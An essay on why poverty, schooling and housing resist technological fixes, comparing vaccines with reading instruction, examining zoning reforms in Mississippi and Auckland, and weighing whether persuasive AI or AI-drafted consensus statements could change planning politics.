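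## Social problems without an agreed measure of success

Scientists can argue about whether bone density is a good proxy for fractures, but they agree that fewer fractures are better. People agree much less about what counts as success in dealing with poverty, schools and housing. In his 1977 book *The Moon and the Ghetto*, the economist Richard Nelson asked why a society that could put people on the Moon could not provide safety, health and good schools in its poor neighbourhoods.

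Part of Nelson's answer was that reaching the Moon was easier. *Can a Moonshot Fix Poverty After All?* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2021) explains that the people behind Apollo largely agreed on what they wanted, had a decent idea of how to do it, and could easily tell what worked. Engineers improved existing rockets and tested the parts separately, and the public only had to pay for the work. The economist Mariana Mazzucato thinks governments could still run missions like Apollo against social problems. Her examples were new programmes with few results, so they are weak evidence against Nelson's view.

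### Vaccines and reading lessons

In *On the Uneven Evolution of Human Know-How*, Nelson (2002) later tried to explain why some fields advance faster than others. Money is one reason, since drug companies neglect tropical diseases whose patients are poor, but Nelson puts more weight on how easily people can experiment. A field advances quickly when people can take a technique out of its usual surroundings, vary it, get a clear result and then repeat it elsewhere.

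Nelson gives the example of lime juice, which doctors learned could prevent scurvy long before anyone knew about vitamins. A ship's captain could easily follow the instruction to give it to sailors. Nelson contrasts this with a US National Research Council finding that pupils may fail to grasp new ideas if lessons don't engage with what they already believe. The finding is useful, but it gives teachers only a general direction. Methods that worked in one school have often failed in others, partly because nobody could specify exactly what the first school had done.

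In 2008 Nelson and Daniel Sarewitz, a professor of science and society, proposed three rules for when a technology can fix a social problem. ASU News' *Experts detail 'rules' of technological fixes* describes how they compared vaccination with teaching children to read.

| Rule | Vaccination | Teaching reading |
|---|---|---|
| The technology itself contains most of what solves the problem | A vaccine works reliably even in a badly run health system | Results depend on the teacher, the class and the child's home |
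| People can judge the result by criteria that few dispute | Vaccinated people rarely catch the disease | No method has won lasting, widespread acceptance |
| Research can improve a standard technique that already exists | Researchers have improved vaccines for two centuries | Teachers have no comparable standard technique |

Sarewitz and Nelson still think governments should fund research on reading, but as long-term exploration with a high risk of failure, and without promising quick results.

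Vaccines clearly work, but people still argue about them. Sarewitz and Nelson wrote that opposition had not stopped the long-term advance of vaccine technology, partly because its benefits are hard to dispute. But controlling a disease also depends on people accepting the vaccine. The United States had more than 2,000 measles cases in 2025, the most in about three decades, even though an excellent measles vaccine has been available since the 1960s.

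An agreed measure of success doesn't make a problem easy, either. Everyone would recognise a successful HIV vaccine, but *Explaining Variation in Medical Innovation* (Yaqub, 2015) reported that most scientists did not expect one soon, even though funders were spending almost $1 billion a year on the search. Yaqub attributes this to the danger of experimenting on people and the lack of a good animal model. The tests HIV researchers do have are poor predictors of whether a vaccine will work. The same two factors explain much of why some of 33 other diseases have vaccines and others don't.

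AI might bring education closer to meeting the first rule. A good teacher's skill is hard to copy, but a school can install the same AI tutor in every classroom. The Turkish and Nigerian trials are mixed evidence for this, because the results depended on how people had set up the tutor and, in Nigeria, perhaps on the teacher in the room. Even so, a tutor that worked well without special setup or a teacher's help would be much closer to a vaccine than any earlier teaching method was.

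### When people dispute the problem itself

Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber, who taught design and city planning at the University of California, Berkeley, went further than Nelson. *Dilemmas in a general theory of planning* (Rittel and Webber, 1973) distinguished "tame" problems from "wicked" ones. A tame problem can be extremely difficult, but people know what a solution would look like, as in chess or the chemical analysis of a compound. The Riemann hypothesis is tame in this sense.

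A wicked problem has no definitive statement, because each way of stating it already implies a remedy. Someone who thinks poverty results from a lack of skills will propose training, someone who blames a weak regional economy will want investment, and someone who sees poverty simply as a lack of money may propose cash payments. Planners also have no natural stopping point, and they can't test a motorway by building it and then remove it without consequences. Rittel and Webber add that "there is no objective definition of equity", so people who agree on all the facts can still disagree about whether a policy succeeded.

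If they are right, a more capable model could better predict the effects of each policy but could not discover which definition of the problem was correct. AI could help more under Nelson's explanation, because research can supply missing know-how.

One objection to Rittel and Webber is that many wicked problems have parts that people can measure and improve. Parents may disagree about what schools are for, but nearly all want their children to read. In 2013 the US state of Mississippi passed a law that trained teachers in phonics, sent coaches to weak schools and made most children who could not read by the end of third grade repeat the year. The state rose from 49th in fourth-grade reading in 2013 to ninth in 2024.

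Mississippi is also a good counterexample to Nelson's pessimism. In *The Moon and the Ghetto revisited*, Nelson still saw little progress by 2011 in how schools educate children. But the ranking probably overstates Mississippi's improvement. Children who repeat third grade are older when they take the fourth-grade test, and researchers disagree about how much of the gain this explains. The state's older pupils also improved less.

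People can make progress on part of a problem while disagreeing about the whole, as the objection says. Somebody still has to choose the part, as Mississippi's legislators did when they decided that reading at about age nine mattered enough to hold children back. Improving one part can also make another worse, for example if schools neglect science to make time for reading. People who value the two subjects differently would then disagree about whether the schools had improved.

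### Housing

When someone from an AI company asked Teslo why she bothered with clinical trial policy, she used housing as an example. She said people have had the technology to build better housing for decades, yet housing is more expensive than ever, because it is "a question of political will, not pure capability".

Her claim is too strong, because builders have not become much better at building. *The Uneven Evolution of Human Know-how*, a slide deck with the same title as Nelson's paper, lists housing design and construction among the fields where progress has been slow. The economists Austan Goolsbee and Chad Syverson found that output per worker in US construction was about 40 per cent lower in 2020 than in 1970, according to official figures. Better designs and capable robots could therefore make houses significantly cheaper to build.

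In the most expensive cities, though, much of the price is for permission to build. Joseph Gyourko and Jacob Krimmel estimated the value of that permission in US cities by comparing the price of a vacant plot where a developer could put a house with what buyers pay for a similar amount of extra land around an existing house. If owners could freely divide their land and build on it, the two prices should be about the same. Around San Francisco, the right to build added roughly $400,000 to the price of a quarter-acre plot. Around Los Angeles, New York and Seattle it added $150,000 to $200,000, and in many other cities it added far less.

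This method measures what the limits cost buyers but not what neighbours gain from them, such as quieter streets. Some of the gap may reflect the ordinary expense of dividing a plot, but that expense is too small to explain a gap of $400,000.

Suppose a home sells for $1 million and costs $300,000 to build. If AI halves the building cost, the saving is $150,000, or 15 per cent of the price. Even that may not reach buyers. If the city allows no additional homes, the same people will compete for the same number of homes, and the landowner can keep most of the saving. Cheaper construction helps buyers much more in cities that let builders add homes.

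AI can also speed up permits. After the fires of January 2025, Los Angeles introduced software that checks the plans for a new house against the building code. Such software shortens the wait to build a house that the rules already allow, but it doesn't decide whether to allow flats on a street of single-family houses.

Housing fits the first of Sarewitz and Nelson's rules fairly well, since a flat provides shelter whoever manages the city, and builders have standard techniques to improve. It fits the rule about agreed criteria badly. Anyone can count new homes, but a fall in prices that helps renters also reduces the wealth of homeowners, who make up about two thirds of US households. Neighbours may care more about parking or sunlight than about the number of homes or their price.

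In 2016 Auckland, New Zealand's largest city, changed its zoning rules to allow denser building on about three quarters of its residential land. The number of homes permitted each year roughly doubled over the next five years. Ryan Greenaway-McGrevy and Peter Phillips compared areas where the rules had changed with areas where they had not, and estimated that the reform led to permits for nearly 22,000 extra homes in five years, about 4 per cent of the city's homes. Greenaway-McGrevy later estimated that rents for three-bedroom homes were more than a fifth lower than they would have been without the reform.

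Economists Cameron Murray and Tim Helm dispute the increase in construction. They argue that the estimate depends heavily on how much building would have happened anyway, since Auckland was already recovering from a slump. Greenaway-McGrevy and Phillips found that their result held even when they allowed for very large shifts of building from one area to another. The reform probably increased building, but the size of the increase is uncertain.

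Auckland adopted new rules for building homes without waiting for its homeowners to agree. The national government had merged the area's eight councils into one in 2010, so a single body had to consider the whole city's need for homes. It then had an independent panel recommend the new rules, and limited the grounds for appeal. These changes gave less power to residents who objected to building on their own street. New Zealand's politicians used existing construction methods and political tools.

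### Could persuasive AI win the argument?

The person Teslo was talking to replied that AI already beat professional debaters and would soon be "hyperpersuasive." The evidence that AI can change people's minds is strong. Hackenburg and colleagues found in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (June 2026) that AI changed people's attitudes more than ordinary people or elite competitive debaters did.

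The team then recruited 19 professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations. The canvassers moved attitudes by 6.9 percentage points on average. AI moved them by 5.9 points more, with an uncertainty range of 4.3 to 7.5, so it was nearly twice as persuasive. In a separate study with real money, AI was nearly three times as effective as the canvassers at raising donations. These conversations were in writing, so the canvassers couldn't use their voices or faces, which makes the results less informative about persuasion on a doorstep.

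The people in these studies had agreed to a conversation, and AI may be less persuasive when politics is incidental to what people are doing. A campaign for new housing would have to get voters to sit through a conversation about planning rules. If one in ten did, and each moved by about 13 points, as people did after talking to AI in the canvasser study, average voter opinion would move by about 1.3 points. That could decide a close referendum, but most planning rules aren't decided by referendum.

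Changing the law takes several more steps. A politician has to put the issue on the agenda, a majority of legislators have to vote for it, the new law has to survive any court challenge, and local officials have to apply it. Jeffrey Lax and Justin Phillips compared public opinion with the law on 39 policies across the US states. States where more people supported a policy were much more likely to have it, but the law matched what the majority wanted only about half the time.

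Housing in Massachusetts is one example. In 2010, 58 per cent of the state's voters chose to keep a law that helps developers of affordable housing get past local objections. Katherine Levine Einstein, David Glick and Maxwell Palmer studied who spoke at planning meetings in 97 of the state's cities and towns. About 63 per cent of the speakers opposed the housing under discussion and 15 per cent supported it. Speakers tended to be older than other voters and were more likely to own their homes. Persuading the general public would do little to change this imbalance, because the people who would live in the new homes often don't know it yet and have no reason to attend.

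Opponents of new housing can use AI too. In Britain, a service called Objector uses it to write residents' objections to planning applications. If both sides have equally persuasive assistants, officials may simply receive more and better arguments from each, and take longer to read them.

AI may be more useful for finding a deal between opposing groups. A new block of flats in San Francisco creates substantial value, and neighbours might accept it if they received some of that value through lower taxes or a new park. A capable model could help work out an offer that most of them would accept, which is difficult and depends on many local details. Somebody with authority would still have to make the offer and honour it.

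### Who would choose the goal

A sufficiently persuasive system could be instructed to argue for more housing or for preserving a neighbourhood. Calling opposition an obstacle assumes that one side already has the right to set the goal. A drug company that wants to prevent fractures rarely faces this difficulty, because its patients want the same thing. An AI company that used its model to change a city's planning rules would be making a choice that residents normally make through elections, and predicting rents more accurately would not give it the right to do so.

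AI might instead help residents choose for themselves. In a 2024 study in *Science*, Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind had small groups of people in Britain write down their opinions on political questions. A language model then drafted a statement that it predicted the group would endorse, and revised it in response to their criticisms. Participants preferred the model's statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time, and the groups were less divided afterwards. This is encouraging, but the participants did not have to live with a decision, and agreement is harder to reach when the outcome will lower the value of someone's house.

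Amodei is more cautious about such problems than about disease. He does not believe governments should hand economic policy to an AI system, even if it could run an economy well. He also mentions corruption, which causes poverty and is made worse by it.

His hopes for poor countries rest partly on East Asia, where several economies grew by about 10 per cent a year in the late twentieth century after their governments made a few good decisions. He suggests that "AI finance ministers and central bankers" might match or beat that record, but says it is an open question how to get governments to adopt them while respecting self-determination. He calculates that the 20 per cent annual growth of his dream scenario would bring sub-Saharan Africa to China's current income per person in five to ten years. Going from his figure of about $2,000 a person to China's roughly $13,000 would take the full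 ten years at that rate, and about twenty at East Asia's.

Amodei links resistance to nuclear power with its dependence on collective political decisions, whereas people can usually choose a medicine for themselves. By that reasoning, he should expect AI to have more trouble with housing than with vaccines, because a family can choose to vaccinate a child but cannot give a neighbour permission to build flats.

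Amodei is least confident about government. He worries that AI will improve propaganda and surveillance, and he says that people who want it to favour democracy will have to fight for that outcome. In a later essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, he called it "deeply unclear" whether political and social systems are mature enough to handle the power AI will bring. He describes his ideas for better government as somewhat vague and possibly utopian.

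One of those ideas is specific enough to test. Amodei imagines an AI assistant that helps people get every public service they are legally entitled to, since many are hard to claim. Legislators have already decided who should receive these services, so the assistant would not have to decide what is fair. A government could offer it to a randomly chosen half of eligible families and compare how many in each half receive everything they are entitled to.
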